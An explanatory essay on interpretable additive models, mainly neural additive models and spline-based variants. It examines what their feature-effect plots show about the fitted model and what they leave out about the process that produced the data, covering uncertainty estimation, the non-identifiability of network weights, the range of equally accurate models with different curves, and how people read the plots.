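# What Interpretable Additive Models Can Say About the Process Behind the Data, and What Plots of Feature Effects Cannot

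## Additive models, effect plots and the claim at issue

An additive model predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one for each feature. A feature is a measured quantity used in the prediction, such as the age of a house or the income of a borrower. Each contribution depends on one feature, or at most a small group of them, so anyone can draw it as a curve, and together the curves show how the model arrives at its predictions. Statisticians have worked with these models since the 1980s. Machine-learning researchers later built them out of decision trees and neural networks, largely for medicine and finance, where people want to see the reasons for a prediction.

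It is less clear what readers may conclude from the curves. The curves describe the model, but people mostly look at them to learn about houses or patients. *Structural Neural Additive Models* (Luber, Thielmann and Säfken, 2023) argued that one popular neural version provides only a plot, and that nothing more about the real world follows from it.

### From a coefficient to a curve

The simplest additive model is the linear model:

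y = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + … + βpxp + ε

Here y is the outcome, x1 to xp are the features, ε is noise, and the βs are coefficients estimated from data. For example, the California Housing data come from the 1990 US census, and each record covers a small area. The task is to predict an area's median house price from eight features: median income, median house age, average rooms and bedrooms per household, population, people per household, latitude and longitude. Suppose the estimated coefficient for income is 40,000 dollars of house price per 10,000 dollars of income (an invented figure, like the others in this example). If two areas match on the other seven features, the model predicts a price 40,000 dollars higher for the one with 10,000 dollars more income.

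A coefficient is easy to read because it is one number, but this means that raising income from 20,000 to 30,000 dollars has to add as much to the predicted price as raising it from 100,000 to 110,000. A straight line also can't follow how prices vary with longitude, since they are high around San Francisco and Los Angeles and lower in between.

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum and dropped the straight lines. Their model has the form

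g(E[y | x]) = β0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_p(x_p)

or, for short, g(E[y | x]) = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j). The expression E[y | x] stands for the average outcome among cases with the feature values x. Each f_j is a shape function: put in a value of feature j, and out comes that feature's contribution. A drawing of f_j over the range of its feature is an effect plot. The intercept β0 is the starting point to which all contributions add. Analysts usually shift every shape function so that its average over the data is zero, because otherwise one could add 1,000 dollars to the income curve, take 1,000 off the age curve, and have a different pair of plots with identical predictions. After the shift, a contribution of zero means "average for this feature". If the intercept is 200,000 dollars, and an area's income contributes +60,000, its house age −10,000 and the remaining features +5,000 together, the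 predicted price is 255,000 dollars.

The function g is the link, which connects the sum to the scale of the outcome. For prices in dollars, g can leave the sum unchanged, so that the sum is the predicted price. With a logarithmic link, each contribution multiplies the predicted price, so a contribution of 0.2 raises it by a factor of about 1.22, whatever the values of the other features. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient survives, the usual link is the log-odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. A given contribution then changes the probability much more near one half than near 0 or 1, where it has almost no effect, so interpreting the curve in an effect plot requires first knowing the scale of the vertical axis.

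Because the model above sums the effects of its features, an extra 10,000 dollars of income adds the same amount in Los Angeles as in the desert. Where that is implausible, the analyst can add a function of two features, say latitude and longitude together, and draw it as a heat map. The accuracy lost by restricting a model to a sum has to be measured. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, compared methods over a range of datasets and scaled the errors so that a standard spline-based additive model scored 1.00. Linear and logistic models averaged 1.45, the best additive model 0.95, and random forests, which combine features without restriction, 0.84. The best additive model thus closed most of the average gap between the linear and logistic models and random forests.

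Three ways of building the shape functions matter for what follows.

- Splines are smooth curves pieced together from polynomials. Hastie and Tibshirani themselves used a simpler smoother, which fits short lines to neighbouring points, and mentioned splines as an alternative, but splines are now a standard choice in the statistical literature that Wood's review *Generalized Additive Models* (2024) covers.
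- Boosted trees entered with Lou and colleagues, who assembled each shape function from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones had left; the explainable boosting machine (EBM) comes from this line of work.
- Neural networks came with Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, who gave every feature a network of its own and trained all the networks together, which makes a neural additive model (NAM).

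People sometimes call plotting these curves "feature visualisation", which is also the name of an unrelated technique for generating images that activate chosen units of a vision network.

### The statistical terms

The data-generating process is the real mechanism that produced the data, or the probability distribution that summarises that mechanism. In a simulation, the process is known. Lou and colleagues generated 10,000 points from the formula y = x1 + x2² + √x3 + log(x4) + exp(x5) + 2 sin(x6) plus random noise and fitted an additive model, so they could compare each fitted curve with the corresponding term in the formula. No such formula is known for Californian house prices, so the analyst has to infer the process from a sample and a statistical model, which is a set of assumptions about how such samples vary.

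For example, suppose 100 house sales in one town have an average price of 210,000 dollars. We assume that the sales are independent and that prices follow a bell curve around the town's true mean, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 50,000 dollars. The true mean is the unknown parameter.

The likelihood of a candidate value such as 205,000 is the probability (strictly, for a continuous quantity, the probability density) of the observed prices if that value were the true mean. It is not the probability that the true mean is 205,000, a confusion that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) singles out. The logarithm of the likelihood, plotted against the candidate values, forms a hill that peaks at 210,000. The sharper the peak, the closer a candidate must be to 210,000 to fit the data nearly as well.

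Fisher information measures that sharpness as the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood at the true parameter value. In well-behaved models this equals the hill's expected curvature there. For the mean of a bell curve, it is the number of observations divided by the squared standard deviation, here 100 / 50,000², so it grows with the sample size and shrinks as the noise increases. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) shows that its reciprocal is exactly the variance of the sample average. The square root of that variance is the standard error, here 5,000 dollars, which is roughly how far the average would typically land from the true mean if someone collected another 100 sales. A model with many parameters has a Fisher information matrix, with one row and one column per parameter. In regular models with enough data, the inverse of this matrix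 approximates the variances and covariances of all the estimates.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which here gives 200,200 to 219,800 dollars. When the assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals computed this way from repeated samples contain the true value, though any single interval either contains it or does not. A confidence band applies the same idea to a curve, with a lower and an upper limit at each value of the feature.

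A null hypothesis is the assumption we test, that some effect is exactly zero. Suppose the state-wide mean is 200,000 dollars and the null hypothesis is that the town does not differ from it. The town's observed average is two standard errors from that mean. The p-value is the probability of a discrepancy at least that large if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the model were true, and here it is about 0.046. The p-value is just under the customary 0.05 and 200,000 is just outside the interval because both results come from the same calculation. In an additive model, the hypothesis of interest is usually that a feature contributes nothing. Because the contribution is a curve, this means that the whole function is zero at every value of the feature, as Yasenov (2026) explains in the blog post *Generalized Additive Models*.

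The words "every other assumption" matter because, as Greenland and colleagues stress, a p-value tests the entire model. A small one may mean that the null hypothesis is false, that the sales were not independent, or that somebody ran twenty analyses and reported the best. Even trained people often misinterpret p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found misreadings in every group. One of the most common was the belief that a p-value is the probability of the hypothesis. Showing estimates with intervals instead of p-values removed some of the errors, but many remained. So adding bands to an effect plot does not guarantee that readers will interpret it correctly.

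### Statements about the model, its stability and the process

An effect plot invites three kinds of statement, and they need different evidence.

Some statements are only about the model. For example, "For an area with this median income, the fitted function adds 60,000 dollars" can be checked with the fitted model alone. Agarwal and colleagues have such statements in mind when they call the graphs of a NAM an exact description of how it computes a prediction. They are right, because the curves, the intercept and the link make up the whole computation, whereas many explanations of other neural networks only approximate what the network does.

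Other statements concern stability, meaning how much the fitted curve would change if the analyst refitted the model to new data from the same process. A single fitted curve cannot show this. The analyst has to assess it from theory, classically using Fisher information, or by refitting the model to varied data. Stability can also vary along a curve, which may hardly change where thousands of areas lie close together but change a lot where there are only six.

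Other statements are about the process, such as the statement that in California in 1990, among areas alike in the other recorded features, those with higher incomes had more expensive houses. The causal statement that raising incomes in an area would raise its house prices is also about the process, but it is stronger. Yasenov notes that additive models do not by themselves deal with causal identification or selection bias.

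In practice, writers move from one of these claims to another without saying so. Agarwal and colleagues report, from their income curve, that house prices increase linearly with median income wherever data are plentiful. Luber and colleagues infer from their house-age curve that builders put up more valuable houses in certain periods. Both are claims about California, drawn from a function fitted to Californian data. They may well be true, but the plots alone do not establish them.

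Confidence intervals are useful and easy to over-read partly because they concern both stability and process. The width of a band measures the stability of the estimate, but its coverage of the true curve is a claim about the process, which holds only as far as the model's assumptions do, including additivity. Hastie and Tibshirani describe their fitting procedure as a way to estimate the best additive approximation to the average outcome, whether or not the real relation is a sum. They add that when features depend on one another, the individual functions may not be unique even though their total is. An analyst could therefore draw a narrow band around an income curve that corresponds to nothing in the housing market.

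### The claim of 2023

Luber and colleagues proposed the structural neural additive model (SNAM), a NAM that replaces the large subnetworks with spline layers that have few parameters. They say it improves what they call intelligibility beyond visualisation. The older NAM lets one visualise the effects of single features, they write, but "no further statements on the underlying data generating process can be made".

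Their reason is that a SNAM's parameters are few and meaningful. The NAMs in their comparison had more than 500,000 parameters, and the SNAMs had fewer than 2,400. Each weight in a SNAM scales one local piece of one curve, so it has a meaning that a weight deep inside a subnetwork lacks. They argue that an analyst can therefore use Fisher information to quantify uncertainty about the parameters, which gives a confidence band around each curve. The analyst can then use hypothesis tests to check whether a feature has an effect at all.

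A NAM's size alone makes the classical approach hard. The number of entries in the Fisher information matrix is the square of the number of parameters, so the matrix has under six million entries for a SNAM with 2,400 parameters and 250 billion for a NAM with 500,000. At least on the California data, the simpler SNAM was also more accurate, with an average error of 0.396 against 0.483 for the better of two NAMs. Some of that lead probably comes from the SNAM modeling latitude and longitude jointly, while the NAM handled them separately.

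Luber and colleagues object that neural additive models had yet to match the confidence bands and tests available for classical ones. Hastie and Tibshirani's 1986 paper on classical additive models already referred readers to a method for confidence bands. It also gave evidence about whether a feature matters, which no single curve displays. In its main example, the five-year survival of 306 breast cancer patients, a model with age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes accounted for 13% of the deviance, a measure of misfit that plays the role of squared error. Without the lymph nodes, the model accounted for 2%.

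As worded, though, the claim about NAMs is very strong, because it rules out further statements by any method. The paper supports it with an argument from the structure of the two models. Its experiments compare predictive accuracy and do not try to put an interval around a NAM's curve. A single sound method for doing so would refute the claim, even if the network's weights all stayed meaningless. The weak point is the inference that uncertainty cannot be measured without meaningful parameters. A band is a claim about the height of a curve, and it is not obvious that one must understand the parameters beneath the curve to find out how much its height would vary from sample to sample.

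## What an effect plot shows and what it leaves out

Whether a NAM can support more conclusions than a plot depends partly on what the plot contains, which depends on how an analyst trains the model and draws its curves.

### From training to drawing

In the NAM that Agarwal and colleagues trained on the California Housing data, each feature has its own subnetwork. The subnetwork takes one number, such as an area's median income, passes it through three layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, and outputs that feature's contribution to the predicted price. Each unit is a ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant (its bias) and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

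Training starts from random weights. For every record in a batch of 1,024, the program sends each feature value through its own subnetwork, adds up the eight outputs and an intercept, and compares the sum with the actual price. It then works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts the weights in all the subnetworks at once. Training runs for up to 1,000 passes through the data, but ends early if the error on a separate validation set stops falling. Because the subnetworks train together, each one fits what the others leave unexplained. The income curve therefore differs from a plot of prices against income alone.

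With K features, training minimises

average of [ l(x, y) + λ1 · (1/K) Σ f_k(x_k)² ] + λ2 · (size of the weights)

Here l(x, y) is the prediction error for one record (for prices, the squared difference between prediction and outcome). The λ1 term keeps each contribution near zero unless the data support a larger one, and the λ2 term keeps the weights small. Agarwal and colleagues could also switch off random units during training, or whole subnetworks, which spreads the contributions over correlated features instead of letting one replace the others. They chose the strength of all these measures by how well the model predicted validation data. The curves therefore depend on the analyst's settings as well as the data.

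After training, the analyst centres each curve at zero, as in other additive models. To draw the curve for income, the analyst feeds its subnetwork a range of incomes and plots the outputs against them. Agarwal and colleagues also shaded the background with pink bars, darker where there are more data. They trained many NAMs, a hundred for the housing plots, and overlaid the curves as thin, semi-transparent lines so that readers can see where the models agree and where they diverge.

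### An exact account of the model

LIME, a widely used method for explaining ordinary neural networks, approximates the network near one input with a simpler model, such as a linear one, which may be inaccurate a short distance away. SHAP divides a single prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) classes both as largely heuristic because they typically rely on local approximations, sampling or assumptions about how inputs vary.

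A NAM needs no such stand-in, because it computes its predictions from the sum of the curves. This also makes it easy to attribute a prediction to individual features. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of income, on the scale of the sum, is the height of the centred income curve at the given income, because income adds the same amount whichever other features have already been counted.

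This makes individual predictions easy to trace. Agarwal and colleagues trained a NAM on anonymised credit applications to predict applicants' credit scores, and compared two people. For the high scorer, the most important features were an average of 235 months on file and no use of the available revolving credit. For the low scorer, they were 57 credit agreements and instalment debts at 68% of the amounts originally borrowed. If the low scorer wanted to contest the score, they would know which entries to check.

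The plots also help analysts find faults in a model. In a NAM trained on the MIMIC-II hospital records to predict deaths in intensive care, the curve for one measure of lung function (the PFratio) drops sharply at exactly 332. Staff usually don't measure the PFratio of healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332. Many low-risk patients were therefore recorded at 332, so the model would underestimate the risk for a patient whose PFratio really was 332. The analyst can correct such an error by redrawing the curve, but had to investigate how the data were prepared to explain the drop. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the plots do not show why the model learned a shape, or what would happen if a doctor lowered a patient's blood pressure.

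### What the drawing lacks

A single curve cannot show how much it would change with new data. The overlaid lines seem to show this, and Agarwal and colleagues write that the lines give a sense of the confidence of the learned curves.

If the lines differed only in their random starting weights, their spread would measure how much the result depends on the starting point. Sampling uncertainty is how much the result depends on which areas happened to be in the data. In the earlier example of 100 house sales, a program would compute the same average of 210,000 dollars from any initial guess, so the spread over restarts is zero, while the standard error is 5,000 dollars. A network's restarts do give different results, because training can end in different places, but they all share any peculiarities of the one sample they were trained on.

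In the ensembles that Agarwal and colleagues evaluated, the members differed in their training data as well as their random starts. A fifth of the records were set aside for testing, and for each member the rest were split at random into training data (70% of the total) and validation data (10%). Each member thus trained on seven-eighths of the same pool, so any two shared most of their records. That overlap makes the spread due to differences in the data too small. If one repeatedly averages a random seven-eighths of the 100 sales, the averages have a standard deviation of about 1,900 dollars, well under half the standard error. With networks, the random starts add an unknown amount of noise. The bundle of lines may therefore be narrower or wider than a proper confidence band, and a reader cannot tell which.

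The plot also lacks a reference for "no effect". The zero line marks an average contribution, so a feature with no effect should have a curve that lies on zero throughout, but a curve estimated from finite data always picks up some noise. To judge whether a gentle slope means anything, readers need to know how much slope and wiggle a useless feature would typically produce. Luber and colleagues write of their own housing plots that the average number of bedrooms seems to have little effect except at large values. That describes the curve fairly, but readers can't tell whether such a small effect is more than noise until someone computes that baseline.

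Even checking that a fitted curve is completely flat can be difficult. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses this problem as confirming that a feature is redundant, meaning that changing it never changes the model's prediction. With continuous features, a fast algorithm exists for splines, but for NAMs and EBMs the problem is coNP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. A spline has a limited number of pieces, each with a simple formula, while the number of pieces in a deep network's curve can grow exponentially with the network's depth. The check also concerns only the model, so a feature that matters a great deal in the housing market can have a flat curve if the model uses a correlated feature instead.

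A curve plotted on its own looks the same where data are sparse as where they are plentiful. The pink bars help by showing where the records are, but they don't show how large the error is where records are few. That error also depends on how much prices vary, so six areas may be enough if their prices are similar but far too few if their prices vary widely.

### Why the weights cannot fill the gap

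Software can report a standard error and a p-value for each coefficient in a linear model. It can't do the same for the weights of a NAM, and the large number of weights isn't the main reason.

Take a single ReLU unit that receives x with weight 2 and bias −1, and passes its output on with weight 3. Its contribution is 3 · max(0, 2x − 1). Now multiply the incoming weight and the bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10. The contribution becomes 0.3 · max(0, 20x − 10), which is the same function. This works for every positive factor c: scale everything coming in by c and everything going out by 1/c, and no prediction changes. Every positive value of the incoming weight therefore fits the data equally well, provided that the outgoing weight adjusts, and an interval for it would run from zero to infinity. Two units in the same layer can also trade places with all their connections, so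 it isn't even clear which weight a hypothesis would be about. (The rescaling argument fails for the capped units that Agarwal and colleagues use in some of their NAMs, but the trading of places does not.)

Statisticians call such parameters non-identifiable. The likelihood, which was a hill in the earlier example, is now a ridge with a level top. The Fisher information in the direction of the ridge is zero, and more data would not change that. A subnetwork with layers of 64, 64 and 32 units has at least 160 such directions, one per unit, so eight subnetworks have at least 1,280.

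The sample size creates a further problem. Luber and colleagues estimate the information matrix with the empirical Fisher information. This method starts with the gradient of the log-likelihood for each record, which lists how the fit to that record would respond to a small change in each parameter. The outer product of this gradient with itself is a matrix of rank one, so it contains information about only one direction in parameter space. The estimate is the average of these matrices over all n records, so its rank is at most n. The California Housing data have 20,640 records, so for a NAM with 500,000 parameters, the estimated information is exactly zero in more than 479,000 independent directions. The matrix is therefore singular and lacks the inverse needed to calculate the variances.

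Singularity is a greater obstacle to using the matrix with ordinary networks than its size, which is the reason Luber and colleagues give. In 4-byte numbers, the matrix would take about 1 terabyte for a network with 500,000 parameters and about 23 megabytes for a SNAM with 2,400. But with the layers listed above, the NAM that Agarwal and colleagues describe for these data has only about 51,000 parameters. Its matrix would fit into about 10 gigabytes but would still be singular.

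A penalty on large weights makes the matrix invertible because it favours one of the many equivalent settings. But in directions where changing the weights doesn't affect the fit, the resulting variance comes entirely from the penalty. Doubling the penalty would halve that variance without adding any information about houses.

All of this concerns the weights, but a curve's height can be well determined even when none of the weights behind it are. The two versions of the unit above, for example, share no weights, yet both contribute exactly 9 at x = 2. Intervals on the curve itself are therefore possible, and later methods use them.

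### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even if each plot shows its model exactly, plots of two models trained on the same data can disagree. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and law, with 457 to 284,807 records each. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The four best-known approaches had nearly the same average AUC across the datasets: 86.6% for EBMs and for another model made of boosted trees, 86.5% for splines, and 86.4% for FLAM, a method that penalises differences between neighbouring values and so produces mostly flat curves with a few steps.

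The models' curves differed widely. On one dataset, which covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is used to predict who will reoffend, a spline model showed a strong effect of race. A greedy variant of the EBM, which always grows its next tree on the most useful feature, showed almost none. Their AUCs were 74.3% and 74.5%, a gap far smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. For the length of a defendant's stay, the spline curve rose steeply while FLAM's was flat. Chang and colleagues attribute part of the spline's rise to over-confident extrapolation where records are few. They attribute the greedy model's weak race effect to a form of concurvity, in which the model can get the same information from other, stronger features that are correlated with race.

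The true curves are unknown in real data, so Chang and colleagues also built datasets where they were known. They kept the real features, replaced the outcomes with ones generated from a fitted additive model, and measured how far each algorithm's curves were from that model's. Algorithms tended to do best when the data came from a model of their own kind. Splines recovered smooth curves well and stepped ones badly, while FLAM did the reverse. Algorithms that predicted well did not always recover the curves well, and splines had the largest gap between their ranks on the two measures. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison left out small datasets, where smoothing helps most.

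In the real intensive-care records, tree-based models and NAMs both show sudden drops in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Both research teams suggest that doctors start more aggressive treatment at these round numbers. But when Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The treatment explanation may be right, and the NAMs' agreement supports it, but a jump in a tree-based curve is weak evidence for it.

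The comparison did not include NAMs, which have the same freedom. Agarwal and colleagues trained NAMs on the intensive-care data with ordinary units and with units designed to fit jumps. The latter gave visibly more jagged curves with about the same accuracy.

These findings also limit what we can learn from a SNAM. The confidence band around a spline curve shows how that curve would vary from sample to sample, but it doesn't account for the possibility that an equally accurate model of another kind would produce a flat curve.

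### How people read the plots

An exact account helps only someone who reads it correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Six worked with plots of an additive model and five with SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38, which produced a spike in the age curve much like the drop at 332 in the hospital data.

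Four of the 11 participants noticed it, although anyone who expressed confusion or suspicion was counted as noticing. One participant using the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same models. When asked what the score axis of the single-feature plots represented, 1.9% described it accurately, 7.5% were partly accurate, 43% did little more than repeat the axis title, and 47.6% did not understand it, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or for the outcomes. These figures combine users of the additive model and users of SHAP. The additive model's users answered more questions about the plots correctly, and with less mental effort, so the misunderstandings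 are not a reason to return to approximations.

Half of the survey's participants saw explanations in which the researchers had swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered confidence in the model, but few people voiced suspicion. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as more ready than not for deployment.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, studied what makes a plot tiring to read. They recruited 83 people online and kept the 57 who answered all five questions of a test on line graphs. They selected 144 plots from a set of 1,120, which came from three kinds of additive model fitted to 20 real datasets, and removed all context. At least 12 people rated each plot for mental effort on a nine-point scale. The number of kinks (peaks and troughs)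 explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings.

That is a strong relation, but it concerns felt effort, not whether anyone drew the right conclusion. A smoother plot may be more comfortable to read, but it can also make faults harder to see. Chang and colleagues found that splines could not represent the sharp drop at a PFratio of 332 and bent the curve between 300 and 600 instead.

### Proofs about a prediction

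Because readers make errors when they interpret plots, proofs might seem a better way to explain a model. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use proofs to explain single predictions. They look for the smallest sufficient set of features, meaning that if these features keep their values, no change in the others within a chosen distance can alter the model's classification.

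The additive structure makes the search manageable. Suppose a loan applicant's total score is +1.0 and the model approves any score of zero or more. Within the permitted distance, the contributions of four features could fall by at most 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the last three all fall as far as they can, the score drops by 0.9 to 0.1 and the loan is still approved, so fixing the first feature is enough to guarantee approval. In a real NAM, nobody can read off these largest falls directly, so the method gets bounds on them from a verifier, a program that proves statements about all inputs in a range. It narrows the bounds until it can rank the features, then repeatedly halves the ranked list to find the cut-off between the features it must fix and those that can vary.

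On two credit datasets, the resulting explanations contained 3.8 and 5.6 features on average. Bassan and colleagues also tried a shortcut, evaluating each curve at 1,000 evenly spaced points, which corresponds to looking at a plot. This was much faster and gave smaller sets, but only 31% and 25% of them were sufficient. Sampling can miss a narrow peak or trough between two points. The function describes the model exactly, but an effect plot only joins a finite set of its points, so it can miss such details too.

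Refaeli and colleagues extended such proofs to NAMs whose terms may combine several features. They showed that finding the smallest sufficient set then becomes as hard, in the worst case, as it is for unrestricted networks, even if each term uses only a small, fixed number of features. The search remains feasible when the terms overlap little, or under a stricter definition of sufficiency that treats each term separately.

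All these proofs apply to a fixed network as its inputs vary. They don't account for sampling uncertainty, which concerns how the network would change if it were trained on different data. A bank could prove that three features are enough to determine an applicant's rejection, retrain the same NAM on another year's customers, and find that those features no longer determine it.

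## Building a model whose parameters have a meaning

The weights of a NAM mean little on their own because infinitely many settings of them produce the same curve. A spline avoids this by fixing a set of simple curves, the basis functions, before the fitting starts. The data then determine only how much of each one to use:

f(x) = B_1(x)β_1 + B_2(x)β_2 + … + B_K(x)β_K

or, for short, f(x) = Σ B_k(x)β_k. Here B_k(x) is the height of basis function number k at x, and β_k is the coefficient that multiplies it. If no basis function is a weighted sum of the others, different coefficients always give different curves. The prediction is also linear in the coefficients, so the methods of ordinary linear regression apply even though the curve itself can bend.

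### A curve made from three numbers

An invented example shows how to read such a model. A feature x takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, with 30 observations at each value. The noise in the outcome has variance 1. The average outcomes at the three values are 9.5, 10.1 and 10.4 respectively, so the overall average is 10.

The spline has knots at 0, 1 and 2. Each basis function is a tent, which equals 1 at its own knot, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring knots, and stays at 0 beyond them. Wood's *Basis Penalty Smoothers* introduces splines with the same tents. At x = 1 the middle tent equals 1 and the other two equal 0, so the height of the curve there is the middle coefficient. Least squares therefore sets each coefficient to the average outcome at its knot. Moving the overall average of 10 into the intercept leaves the centred estimates (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4).

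These three numbers describe the whole curve. At x = 0.5 the first two tents both equal 0.5, so the curve's height is 0.5 · (−0.5) + 0.5 · 0.1 = −0.2. The slope between two knots is the difference between their coefficients divided by the distance between the knots. The slope is 0.6 between 0 and 1 and 0.3 between 1 and 2, so raising x from 0 to 1 adds twice as much to the prediction as raising it from 1 to 2. We would read the coefficients the same way with three observations at each point instead of 30, if the averages were the same. The sample size and the noise affect only how wide a confidence band around the curve must be and whether a flat curve could have produced the same data.

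### The type of basis

Tent functions give the curve corners, which few real effects have. A cubic regression spline still uses the curve's heights at the knots as its coefficients, but connects them with cubic polynomials whose slopes and curvatures match where they meet. With k knots, these polynomials have 4k − 4 coefficients in total. mgcv lists only k because the matching conditions, together with zero curvature at the two ends, fix all the others, as Wood (2007) explained to a user in *gam function in the mgcv library*.

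The slopes can still be calculated from the heights, but each slope now depends on more than two of them. The R Project's *Penalized Cubic regression splines in GAMs*, a page of the mgcv documentation, mentions a matrix that converts the heights at the knots into second derivatives there. The heights and second derivatives together determine the slopes. In the example, the cubic curve through −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 has slopes of 0.675, 0.45 and 0.225 at the three knots. Halfway between 0 and 1, its height is about −0.17, where the tents gave −0.20. We can't tell from the data which is closer to the truth, because there are no observations at 0.5.

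B-splines are another common choice. Carrizosa, Guerrero and Durbán (2026), in *Automatic knot selection in smooth additive models*, give the recipe. It starts with blocks that equal 1 between two neighbouring knots and 0 elsewhere, and repeatedly blends each function with its neighbour. One round of blending produces tents. Three rounds produce smooth bumps, each four knot intervals wide. Because the bumps overlap, a coefficient is now the weight of a local bump and no longer the height of the curve. With evenly spaced knots, the height at a knot is

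(β_{k−1} + 4β_k + β_{k+1}) / 6

so raising one coefficient by 0.6 lifts the curve by 0.4 at the centre of its bump and by 0.1 at the knots on either side. The slope at the knot is β_{k+1} − β_{k−1} divided by twice the spacing.

A coefficient can also stand for a change of slope. The tent curve in the example is the same function as

f(x) = −0.5 + 0.6x − 0.3 · max(0, x − 1)

with a starting height, an initial slope, and a change of slope at x = 1. The last term is a ReLU unit, so this basis resembles a one-layer network with fixed kinks. Its weakness is numerical. A small change in an early slope moves everything to the right of it, and the further away, the more. *Controlled Learning of Pointwise Nonlinearities in Neural-Network-Like Architectures* (2024) avoids this basis for its poor conditioning, meaning its sensitivity to small errors, and stores the heights at the nodes instead. Computing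 the curve at any x then involves at most two basis functions.

In some bases, a coefficient doesn't correspond to any particular part of the curve. By default, mgcv uses functions that each span the whole range of the feature and go from smooth to increasingly wiggly, so each coefficient is the weight of one of these functions. For these curves, mgcv still computes intervals just as it does for the others.

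The three tents and the three terms of the ReLU formula can produce exactly the same curves, and a fixed calculation converts one set of coefficients into the other. If the analyst penalises the shape of the curve in both cases, the uncertainty band around it is the same too. Giving each coefficient a meaning therefore mainly helps the person reading the model, whereas Luber and colleagues say it is the reason uncertainty can be quantified.

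### Number and place of the knots

Wood shows how to choose the number of knots using measurements of acceleration over time. A curve built from 40 evenly spaced tents was far too wiggly because it followed the noise. He experimented and found that 15 seemed reasonable. He calls this method "a bit fiddly and ad hoc", and it becomes much harder with eight features, because each needs its own number of tents.

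Analysts can space the knots evenly over the range of the feature, or evenly through the observations, as mgcv does for cubic regression splines. The second method puts a knot at every tenth value when there are 101 observed values and 11 knots. The curve can then bend more where data are plentiful and stays stiff where they are scarce. This is usually sensible, but a sharp change among a few expensive areas may fall between two knots.

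A smooth function needs few knots. Wood explains that if the true curve is smooth enough, the error of a cubic spline approximation shrinks with the fourth power of the number of knots, so doubling the knots cuts this error to about a sixteenth. The error from noise shrinks much more slowly as data accumulate. To balance the two errors, the number of basis functions should grow roughly between the ninth and the fifth root of the sample size, so a thousand times more data would require only two to four times as many functions.

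Some methods select the knots automatically. Carrizosa and colleagues start with many knots and remove those that do little. With tents, a knot does nothing if the slopes on both sides are equal. If the heights in the example had been −0.45, 0 and 0.45, the analyst could have removed the knot at 1 without changing the curve. Their method used many fewer basis functions than the usual approach and predicted about as well. The remaining knots can also be informative because they mark where the effect changes its behaviour.

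### The smoothing penalty

The usual approach is to use more knots than necessary and penalise wiggliness. For an outcome with bell-shaped noise, the analyst chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ ∫ f''(x)² dx

where the first sum measures the misfit over the observations. The second derivative f''(x) measures how quickly the slope changes at x. Squaring it and adding it up over the range gives a total that is zero for a straight line and large for a curve with many sharp bends. The smoothing parameter λ sets the price of bending. With λ = 0 the data alone shape the curve, while a very large λ forces it into a straight line.

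Tents have corners, where f'' does not exist, so Wood replaces the integral with the squared second differences of the coefficients. The example's unpenalised estimates, (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4), have only one such difference, β_1 − 2β_2 + β_3 = −0.5 − 0.2 + 0.4 = −0.3, which is the change of slope at the middle knot. With λ = 5, the estimates become (−0.475, 0.05, 0.425). The slopes are now 0.525 and 0.375, so the penalty has halved the change between them. As λ grows further, the estimates approach (−0.45, 0, 0.45), the best-fitting straight line. P-splines are B-splines combined with this kind of penalty.

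Penalising the coefficients makes the model's effective number of parameters less obvious. With λ = 5, the three coefficients can still set the curve's level and tilt freely, but its bend responds only half as strongly to the data as it would without the penalty. The curve therefore has 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, with one for its overall level, one for its tilt and half of one for its bend. In one of Wood's illustrations with 40 coefficients, different values of λ gave about 4.5, 11.8 and 28.8 effective degrees of freedom.

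The exact number of knots now hardly matters, provided there are enough. *Basis dimension choice for smooths* in mgcv describes the package's default numbers as essentially arbitrary, and they limit the effective degrees of freedom. Wood shows how to check whether the limit is too low. Two curves in one of his models had a maximum of 5. One used 3.16, and its residuals (the differences between outcomes and predictions) showed no pattern. The other used 4.98. When he fitted a new curve with 12 basis functions to the model's residuals, it used 9.9 degrees of freedom, a sign that the original curve had missed a lot of structure.

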